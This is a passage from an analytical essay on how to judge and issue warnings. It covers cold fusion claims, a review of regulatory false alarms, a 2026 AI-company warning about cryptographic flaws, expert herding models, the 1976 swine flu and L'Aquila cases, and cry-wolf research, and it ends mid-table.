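The following spring, Rossi's device finished a year-long test in Florida, and the appointed assessor reported that it had put out many times more energy than it took in. Rossi's American backer, Industrial Heat, didn't believe the result and refused to pay him an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in a settlement in 2017. Price saw a demonstration in Stockholm that year and was not convinced. By 2019 he had acknowledged that Rossi had not proved his claim and that there was "evidence of dishonesty", especially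 in his dealings with Industrial Heat.

Price had also bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years Rossi or another inventor, Robert Godes, would produce enough evidence to make it more likely than not that their devices worked. Three physicists judged the bets in 2019 and decided against him on both.

The critics who dismissed Rossi without studying his reactor were right about him, and they saved themselves years of work. Judging claims by reputation is quick, and most of the claims it rules out deserve it. But a bad reputation also keeps away sceptics who could test a claim properly. Google didn't have to believe Rossi to run such a test. From 2015 it spent about $10 million on a search for cold fusion at several universities. The researchers found no evidence for it, though they hadn't managed to create all the conditions that its supporters consider necessary. Suppose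 someone had given cold fusion a 5 per cent chance beforehand, and thought that such a search had an even chance of finding it if it were real. The failure should lower their estimate to about 2.6 per cent.

Price proposes 5 per cent as the bar for serious attention, and the judges of his bets were more open to the idea that cold fusion met it than some of his opponents were. He would have been on firmer ground defending only that, but he repeatedly went well beyond it. In January 2022 he gave at least an 80 per cent chance that a Japanese company, Clean Planet, was producing heat by a nuclear process. He reasoned that the claims had to be true, sincere mistakes or deception, and he thought mistakes unlikely and deception almost out of the question. He had used much the same argument about Rossi. He also pointed to hundreds of papers by other researchers, but positive results are weak evidence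 unless one knows how many laboratories found nothing and moved on to other work.

### How many false alarms were really false?

A listener can't learn how often warnings are sound from single cases like Rossi and the ulcer researchers. Hansen and Tickner tried to answer part of that question in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published as a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, in 2001, had covered only missed alarms. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precautions but received none they considered suitable.

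Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation of a health or environmental risk. They searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, but most cases came from a handful of works by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. For this evidence they relied on international expert reviews where they could, then national ones, then journal articles.

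| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| The science was still unsettled | About a third | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No government had acted, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the precaution had swapped one risk for another | Most of the rest | The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
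| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight |

They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced and that false alarms are rare compared with missed ones. The second claim doesn't follow from the sample. Only four of the 88 cases, under 5 per cent, were false alarms, but the cases came from complaints about regulation, not a random selection of warnings. The sample therefore left out false alarms that no critic wrote about and most of the warnings that proved correct.

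The definition also suits a regulator better than a listener. Hansen and Tickner don't count the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents, because no government restricted the vaccine. They also require strong evidence of safety before they call an alarm false, and such evidence is hard to get. At the time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Excluding the unsettled cases leaves four false alarms and about 30 real risks, so false alarms make up about 12 per cent. Counting warnings like the one about MMR would raise that share further.

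Some of the real risks were smaller than the original warnings suggested. Critics had written that acid rain did little or no harm to American forests. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because a 1996 federal assessment found damage to sensitive forests, particularly high-altitude spruce and fir. The same assessment found no known harm to most other forests. A critic could fairly say that the alarm was partly right and partly exaggerated, which Hansen and Tickner's categories don't allow for.

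The European Environment Agency's volume is not neutral either. Its chapter on the precautionary principle, *More or less precaution?*, blames opposition to the principle on vested interests and on scientists who are too attached to established ideas. The review's most convincing result is therefore that about a third of the cases critics had picked as examples of overreaction turned out to be real dangers, because this result depends least on the review's definitions.

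### "The experts were wrong before"

A past false alarm is a reason to trust similar forecasts less, but it doesn't show that a new danger is negligible. People often dismiss a new warning by pointing to an old one that proved false, such as in 1976, when experts feared a swine flu epidemic and none came. Even if 19 out of 20 comparable warnings had been false, the next one would still have a 5 per cent chance of being right, which is 25 times the 0.2 per cent threshold for strengthening the town's dam.

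Experts have also been wrong when reassuring people. Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Price recounts that Leo Szilard worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Anyone who rejects experts' warnings because experts make mistakes has to reject their reassurances for the same reason.

Past false alarms are a stronger reason to doubt a warning when one person keeps using the same failed method. If a preacher has used the same passage of scripture to announce ten dates for the end of the world, nobody needs to prepare for the eleventh. They are a weak reason when the earlier alarms came from influenza specialists and the new one comes from computer scientists, even if both groups are called "the experts". The list of past mistakes also needs checking, since many of the supposed false alarms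 in Hansen and Tickner's sample weren't false.

### When the evidence is secret

A listener can ask most experts to show their data, but Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, gave none when they issued a joint warning on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

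The secrecy is not much evidence either way, because honest researchers would hide a real attack from criminals and hostile governments, and someone who had exaggerated a minor finding would also want to keep the details private. The actions of people with access to the evidence are more useful to look at. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they have brought that forward to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and unlikely to be done for a bluff.

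On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, wrote that the agency "does not make these sorts of statements lightly". He quotes another cryptographer, who observed that the NSA now accepts a hybrid system, which combines an old algorithm with a new one, after always recommending against it.

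Outside experts tried to infer the rest from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. Several suspected a weakness in widely used elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics behind much of today's encryption. Schneier then heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness to read a message, so a listener who took the word in its ordinary sense would have panicked for no reason.

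People who had been briefed made confusing public statements. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) describes how the head of the internet company Cloudflare told people not to ignore the news, then softened his message and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Many academic cryptographers kept quiet. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they talked. Their silence therefore didn't show that they were calm.

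On 3 December, two days before the companies' statement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists that the discovery behind the NSA's warning was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, also confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. Many people had confused it with an unrelated attack on newer cryptography that Anthropic had published that week, and his confirmation cleared this up.

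But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Suppose a listener gave the NSA's account an 80 per cent chance of being accurate. If British mathematicians then confirmed it with their own check, one that would confirm 95 per cent of true findings and 5 per cent of false ones, the listener should be almost 99 per cent sure. If the NCSC was relying on the NSA's word, the figure should stay at 80 per cent. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody had checked the mathematics, but his remarks, as Martin reports them, don't establish that Britain had done so independently.

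Everyone who spoke about the flaws had interests of their own. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that both AI companies hoped to go public in what could be record-breaking offerings. A model that finds flaws in the world's encryption impresses investors, though it may also worry them and invite regulation. The NCSC was already pressing organisations to switch, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that its deadlines "aren't optional". Soghoian notes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which has slipped weaknesses into security standards, and asks whether it already knew about these flaws and kept them for its own use.

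A person's interest in giving a warning is a reason to doubt it only to the extent that the interest makes them likely to give the same warning when there is no danger. Boisjoly's warning was credible partly because he spoke against his company's commercial interest. The editorial in *Nature* that dismissed fears of human extinction through AI argued that such talk helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. That could be a reason to discount a technology chief executive's warning, but it is a much weaker reason to discount one from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom Price cites as one of the leading scientists who are worried. Critics of warnings have interests too. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products.

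Listeners also have to take the reassuring half of the cryptography announcement on trust. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm people after a week of alarm in which the price of bitcoin plunged. A listener should count a message that several parties agreed on beforehand as roughly one opinion.

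A business can act sensibly without settling whom to believe. It would have to replace its old encryption eventually because of quantum computers, so the main drawback of trusting the warning is having to hurry, which may do considerable harm. Soghoian fears that rushed upgrades will take important systems offline. The warning also surprised Schneier at first, because cryptographers have studied the new algorithms less than the old ones, and AI might find flaws in the new ones too. A hybrid system reduces the risk from such flaws, since an attacker would have to break both the old and new algorithms. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The two companies that made the discoveries plan to finish more than three years earlier.

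## Deciding whether to speak when it may cost you

Suppose an engineer thinks the town's dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing. That is far above the town's action threshold, so the councillors would want to know. She may still keep quiet, because she alone would be embarrassed if she warned them and the dam held, while most of the loss from a failure would fall on the town.

### The private threshold

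Let G be what the engineer gains if she warns and the dam fails, such as credit and trust. Let R be what she loses if she warns and nothing happens. If p is the chance of failure, an engineer who cares only about her own position will speak when pG is greater than (1 − p)R, which simplifies to

p > R/(R + G)

If R is four times G, she will speak only when the chance of failure is above 80 per cent, even though the town would want to hear from her at 0.2 per cent.

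This assumes that her warning doesn't save the dam. If the town listens and repairs it in time, there is no disaster to prove her right, and her threshold rises.

| If the danger is real | Lowest chance at which she gains by speaking |
|---|---|
| The dam fails despite her warning | 80% |
| The warning saves the dam half the time, and she then gets neither credit nor blame | 89% |
| The warning always saves the dam, and she gets neither credit nor blame | She never gains |
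| The warning saves the dam half the time, and people then call it a false alarm | She loses even if she is certain |

She can also lose by staying silent. If the dam fails and people discover that she knew, she loses some amount S, which lowers her threshold to R/(R + G + S). If R is still four times G and S is 15 times G, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. S matters only if somebody can find out what she knew, for example from a memo. All these figures are invented, and real values must differ widely between a tenured professor and an engineer on a one-year contract.

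### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

How much an expert suffers for a mistake also depends on what other experts said. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. The same reasoning applies when a town asks two experts, one after the other, whether its dam is safe.

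1. Each expert is either good or poor, and nobody knows which, including the experts.
2. A good expert sees evidence that usually points to the truth. A poor one sees noise.
3. Good experts tend to see the same evidence, so they are usually right together or wrong together.
4. The second expert hears the first one's answer before giving her own.
5. When the truth comes out, employers judge the experts by whether they were right and whether they agreed.

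Suppose half of all experts are good, the evidence that good experts share is right 80 per cent of the time, and poor experts are right half the time. If employers assume that both experts reported honestly, they will rate the second expert as follows.

| The second expert was | Chance that she is good |
|---|---|
| Right, and so was the first | 65% |
| Right, but the first was wrong | 53% |
| Wrong, and so was the first | 46% |
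| Wrong, but the first was right | 13% |

An expert's reputation suffers little when a colleague makes the same mistake, because the same evidence could have misled two good experts, but it suffers much more when she is wrong alone, since two good experts would not have disagreed. Suppose the first expert calls the dam safe, the second sees evidence of danger, and safety and danger were equally likely beforehand. Each expert is then equally likely to be right. The second expert's rating will average 33 per cent if she dissents and 56 per cent if she agrees. She would have to be about 88 per cent sure of her own view for dissent to give her the better average rating. Employers who realise this will learn nothing from her agreement.

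Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that experts may herd even if good experts' errors are uncorrelated. The answer that looks likelier from the start is also the one most likely to make an expert look good. This is especially bad for rare disasters. With the figures above, even the first expert, who has nobody to copy, will report honestly only if the chance of disaster before she looks is between 35 and 65 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, her evidence of danger raises it to just under 2 per cent, so "safe" will still probably prove right.

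That result depends on experts having to answer yes or no and caring only about reputation. People also copy each other for the better reason that earlier speakers may know something. Financial analysts tend to make the same errors, but either reason could explain that.

Experts can also protect themselves by giving less specific advice. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can say "do this" or "do this if a certain condition holds". Conditional advice is more useful if the expert is competent, but it also lets people find out whether he is. In one example, only a quarter of experts are competent, and adding the condition raises the chance of a correct decision from 50 to 60 per cent. An expert who has more to lose by looking incompetent than to gain by looking competent may still leave the condition out.

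### Evidence that experts understate dangers

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past forecasts with what happened and concluded that climate scientists had more often understated changes than exaggerated them, though critics often accuse them of exaggerating. In 2001 the UN's climate panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures rose roughly as the panel's later reports had projected. Its first report had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise.

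Part of the explanation may be what happens to scientists who raise a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because its researchers had measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011 the Arctic did develop an ozone hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years.

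In interviews with Brysse and a colleague, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' own best guesses about climate change were in many cases more pessimistic than those in the panel's reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the reports, said that all the reports had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought that authors had become more careful after the fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

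In 2007 the panel projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of polar ice, which its models could not represent, and said so in a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists estimated rises of up to two metres. Several of the panel's authors told the interviewers that leaving out the acceleration was the best judgement they could have made at the time.

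The evidence that climate scientists understated some dangers is fairly good, though it covers only a few forecasts. The evidence about why they did so is weaker. A model that omits melting ice will produce a low estimate whether or not its makers fear ridicule. Brysse and colleagues put more weight on scientists' general distaste for drama. They point out that many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had a stake in the answer.

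Forecasters elsewhere may worry too little about being wrong. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 forecasting experts about the harm that forecasts can do. One said that some people are so fascinated by producing forecasts that they don't necessarily think about how others will use them. A data scientist at Google told them that flawed forecasts had contributed to the collapse of the retailer Target in Canada, where it lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores, harming people other than the forecasters.

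### Punished for acting: swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One soldier died, about a dozen others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that several hundred had caught it. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Investigators searched worldwide and found no other cases except in people who had been near pigs.

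The government's vaccine advisers met at the CDC on 10 March. Drug companies had just finished making the next winter's vaccine, and would soon slaughter the roosters they needed to produce more. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review for the next health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found that most advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. The advisers didn't share these figures at the meeting because they considered them personal judgements, not science. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible.

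CDC staff knew they might be blamed either way. One of them told Neustadt and Fineberg that if a pandemic came, millions of people might be angry that they couldn't get a shot in time, and if none came, everyone would accuse the agency of crying wolf. A senior official from another agency warned the CDC's director, David Sencer, how it would look if people died and it came out that "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". These officials feared blame for doing nothing and sincerely believed in preventive medicine, so they acted when the chance of a pandemic was far below 80 per cent.

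One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of injecting it, but so mildly that other members barely remembered the question. Two health officials from New Jersey had similar doubts. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, didn't encourage any of them to go on. His staff had already rejected storage because a shot takes two weeks to work, and influenza could spread through a city in that time.

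Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing in his memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". He and his colleague Millar later wrote in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with the 1918 pandemic. But the second fact listed in the memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans then.

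President Gerald Ford approved the $137 million plan. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. *Califano Comes In*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's review, gives the risk as about one case in 105,000 people vaccinated and one death in two million. For 40 million people, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

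The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, decided to replace Sencer. His team thought Sencer had led the CDC for too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. They told Sencer on 4 February 1977 and promised to keep the decision confidential. Three days later the news leaked while Sencer was presenting at a televised meeting, and Califano took him aside to talk in full view of the press. Reporters assumed Califano had just fired him over swine flu. An epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer was "canned for doing his job".

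Sencer later became New York City's health commissioner, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2011) reported that people in public health continued to respect him. But 34 years after he left the CDC, the first sentence of his Associated Press (2011) obituary described his career as "tainted" by the swine flu campaign.

Sencer and Millar argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone would have prevented half of those deaths. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, vaccination would have saved 500 lives on average and killed about 100 of the 200 million people vaccinated. Below a 0.4 per cent chance, it would have killed more people than it saved. Making the vaccine in spring was therefore easier to justify than injecting it in autumn, after months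 without a new outbreak. The officials did not know about the side effect beforehand, but they could have answered Alexander's question.

### Punished for reassuring: L'Aquila, 2009

Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a government panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists from the meeting and Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department, with manslaughter.

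Italy put seven people, including scientists, on trial after an earthquake. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, they were charged with assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public, and so contributing to 29 of the deaths. Many people abroad believed the charge was failing to predict the earthquake, but Shore (2012) points out in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* that the prosecutor began by saying nobody could have predicted it.

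De Bernardinis reassured the public that there was no danger and that the small tremors were a good sign because they released energy. But the scientists had said that the chance of a major earthquake was the same as before. Residents testified that they had stopped taking their usual precautions after tremors because of what officials told them. Prosecutors said this was why some people slept indoors on the night of the earthquake, as Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports.

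| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | The trial court convicts all seven and sentences each to six years in prison |
| 10 November 2014 | The appeal court clears the six scientists and reduces De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended |
| 20 November 2015 | Italy's Supreme Court upholds both decisions |

The trial court's sentences were two years longer than the prosecutor had requested. According to Physics World, the trial judge blamed the defendants for taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso. Mackinnon (2014) reported for AFP that the appeal judges concluded the six scientists had committed no crime. Cartlidge (2015) reported in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* that the whole legal process lasted five years.

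Shore, a physicist at the University of Pisa, wrote before the appeals and thought the convictions were justified. He argued that only the scientists on the panel could have corrected the official message, and they didn't. Their silence was a serious failure, even though the courts decided it was not manslaughter. Shore is less convincing when he suggests that advising caution would have had no downside, since families can't sleep in their cars through months of tremors. But the scientists could have said publicly that the risk was no lower than usual, and residents could have kept their old habit of going outside when the ground shook.

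Sencer lost his job after acting on a small chance of disaster, and the courts convicted De Bernardinis for denying that there was such a chance. An expert who looks at both cases may conclude that it is safest to say nothing and stay off government panels. The scientists at L'Aquila had made reasonable statements about the risk, but they still spent years under threat of prison before escaping punishment.

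### When there is a duty to speak

The formula for the private threshold leaves out most engineers' concern for the people living below the dam. Suppose the engineer's warning would save the town if the danger is real, and saving it is worth V to her. Her threshold is then R/(R + G + V). With R at four times G, she would speak at a 0.2 per cent chance of real danger if saving the town mattered about 2,000 times as much to her as getting credit. She could easily care that much when thousands of lives are at risk. But if only one warning in a hundred leads anyone to act, saving the town would have to matter about 200,000 times as much. Many people may therefore stay silent because they expect to be ignored, rather than because they are selfish.

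Her duty to speak is strongest when she knows something that the people in danger don't and they rely on her to tell them. Brysse and colleagues ask what scientists are preserving their credibility for, if not to alert people to real hazards. If others give a false reassurance in her name, she also has a duty to correct it, even if she could otherwise have stayed silent. Her silence is not excused if the dam holds. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely, having put others at risk without harming them. By the same reasoning, she did nothing wrong if she gave a careful warning and the dam turned out to be sound.

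Silence is defensible if the people in charge already have all her evidence, or if a colleague will finish checking it well before the dam could fail. It can also be right to withhold details that would help an attacker, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the flaws they found in cryptography. Nobody has to sacrifice a career for a warning that almost certainly won't change anything. But if she fears losing her job, she has more reason to look for a safer way to speak than to say nothing.

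One less risky way to speak up is to find an ally first. In the example with two experts, the employers put the chance that the second expert was good at 13 per cent if she alone was wrong, but at 46 per cent if both were. The ally should check the evidence separately, or both may make the same mistake. At the 1976 meeting, Alexander and the officials from New Jersey had similar doubts but don't seem to have acted together. Sencer would have found it harder to pass over a question that three people had agreed to ask.

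She can also start in private, where fewer people will remember a false alarm. But managers can easily ignore a private warning, as Thiokol's did when Roger Boisjoly wrote to them six months before the Challenger accident. She should put the warning in writing and decide in advance how long to wait for an answer before going to someone else. Whistleblower laws may protect her job if she does go to someone else.

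The engineer also risks less if she states a probability. If she says the dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing and it holds, she can point out that she had said this was the more likely outcome. If that reduced R from four times G to a quarter of G, her private threshold would fall from 80 to 20 per cent. The vaccine advisers could have said in March 1976 that they put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent. Some people would still have called the programme a fiasco, but the advisers could have replied that they had always thought a pandemic unlikely. The engineer will also risk less if she asks for an inspection before an evacuation, because the town will lose little if the inspectors find nothing.

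## Wording a warning and staying credible after false alarms

If an engineer warns that the town's dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing, it will probably hold. If people then stop listening to her, nobody may act when she has stronger evidence. This fall in response after false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect. American forecasters worry about it because most of their tornado warnings are false, although the evidence that false alarms destroy trust is weaker than people might expect from the fable.

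### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they would receive painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. He found that each cancellation made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024). Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) inspired much of the later research. But an emergency manager also needs to know whether people who trust a warning less will still act on it.

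*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with 354 students who played managers of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. Most students had a computer aid that advised them whether to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. The full results are in the dissertation the paper is based on, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014). In the last two columns, 1.00 means students made the same choices as those without advice, and a higher number means they followed the advice more.

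| Chance of a freeze at which the aid advised salting | Share of its alarms that were false | Influence of advice alone | Influence of advice with the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students followed the most cautious aid less than the aids set at 20 or 30 per cent, which is a cry-wolf effect. But they also ignored the least cautious aid, probably because it had given no warning on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

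A larger experiment compared the harm from false and missed alarms. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave 2,000 people in Britain 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons. Extreme weather would wipe out the points, and participants said how much they would pay for protection. Each season's forecast gave a probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60 per cent or more. For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, another got a false alarm nearly half the time, and a third got a missed alarm nearly half the time. In the tenth, everyone got an accurate forecast.

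| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning in season ten | Average offer without a warning in season ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to missed alarms | 349 points | 202 points |

A history of false alarms lowered the average offer after a warning by about 8 per cent, or 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was small but lasting, as false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. People who had lived through missed alarms paid more whether or not they got a warning, perhaps because they had learned that the forecasts were too low.

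### Tornadoes and a faulty siren

Researchers study the effects of false tornado warnings by comparing places that have had different numbers of them, since they can't issue false warnings to real towns at random. The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) did this for American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other differences between areas, but they had no data on whether the victims had ignored a warning.

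For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. They estimated that where a county's share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower. Yet people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. People's responses did not depend on how common they thought false alarms were. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

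A later survey of about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often. The survey was a weak test, because about 87 per cent of warnings in the average participant's county were false and few participants lived anywhere with reliable warnings.

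Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who perceived more false alarms trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. Perceived missed alarms had the same effect. These findings come from a survey, and people don't always respond to warnings the way they say they would.

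The town of Carnation in Washington State had a much worse experience. It lies below a 200-foot dam whose siren gave eight false alarms between July 2020 and March 2024. The first time, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and cars jammed the roads out of town. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found nobody coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Residents had good reason to doubt the siren, because there had been no danger behind any of the eight alarms. A false tornado warning is weaker evidence against the next one, because it usually follows a real storm.

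These studies suggest that false alarms usually make people somewhat less responsive, and that a long series of baseless ones can have a much larger effect. None of them shows that one honest false alarm ruins a person's credibility.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

People in an experiment find out at once that an alarm was false, but after a real tornado warning nobody officially tells residents whether a tornado formed, so they may not notice when a warning was false. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define one, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause. Some of the second group spoke of being lied to.

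In official statistics, a warning counts as a false alarm even if a tornado touched down just outside the area it covered. *False alarms and close calls*, a 2007 paper on warning accuracy, argues that the official figures therefore misstate the number of false alarms. A family that watched a tornado pass two miles away may trust the next warning more, even though their county's official false alarm rate is high.

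In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 256 participants responded to alarms while doing other tasks. When they couldn't check an alarm and no more than half of the alarms were true, most participants ignored many of them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort. People who hear a tornado siren can also check, by looking at the sky or turning on the television, so earlier false alarms may lead them to check more often rather than ignore the siren. But checking takes time, as it did in Joplin.

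### How often a forecaster should warn

If false alarms do make an audience less willing to obey, a forecaster may have to keep quiet about some dangers that are worth acting on. Roulston and Smith showed this by modifying the usual comparison of cost and loss so that the share of people who obey falls as the share of false warnings rises.

Suppose that evacuating a town costs $1 million and would save $10 million if a flood came, so the threshold for acting is a 10 per cent chance of a flood. Over the years the forecaster sees 10 strong signals, each with a 60 per cent chance of a flood, and 50 weak ones, each with a 12 per cent chance. Suppose also that 90 per cent of people obey if she warns only on strong signals, but 60 per cent obey if she warns on all of them.

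| When she warns | False warnings | Net saving if everyone obeys | Net saving if false alarms put people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signals only | 4 of 10 | $50 million | $45 million |
| All signals | 48 of 60 | $60 million | $36 million |

Every weak signal is above the action threshold, but warning on all of them makes the town worse off because fewer people then obey the strong warnings. Any warning exactly at the action threshold saves nothing on average, but it will probably be false and so make people less likely to obey the others. The forecaster should therefore set her warning threshold somewhat higher than the action threshold. In this example, that means six of the twelve expected floods come without a warning.

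American tornado forecasters have faced the same trade-off. Between 2011 and 2015, false alarms fell from 73 to 70 per cent of their warnings, but the share of tornadoes they warned about fell from 75 to 58 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. That is roughly four fewer false alarms for each additional tornado they missed. Simmons told the paper that reducing false alarms had merit. Whether the trade was worth it depends on how many more people obeyed the remaining warnings.

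LeClerc's experiment suggests that adding a probability to the advice works better than raising the threshold for giving it. Raising the aid's threshold from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly change how much students trusted the forecasts, how often they followed the advice or how well they decided. Keeping it at 20 per cent and adding the probability of a freeze made them follow the advice more and cut their expected costs from about $1,050 to $991 a night. A forecaster who gives a probability also doesn't have to guess how many false alarms her listeners will tolerate.

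### A recommendation, a probability or both

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared these ways of warning. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50 per cent. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75 per cent. Because the average chance was lower than that, a student without a forecast did best to take the risk every time.

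| What students saw in each round | Bought protection when it was worth buying | Took the risk when protection wasn't worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
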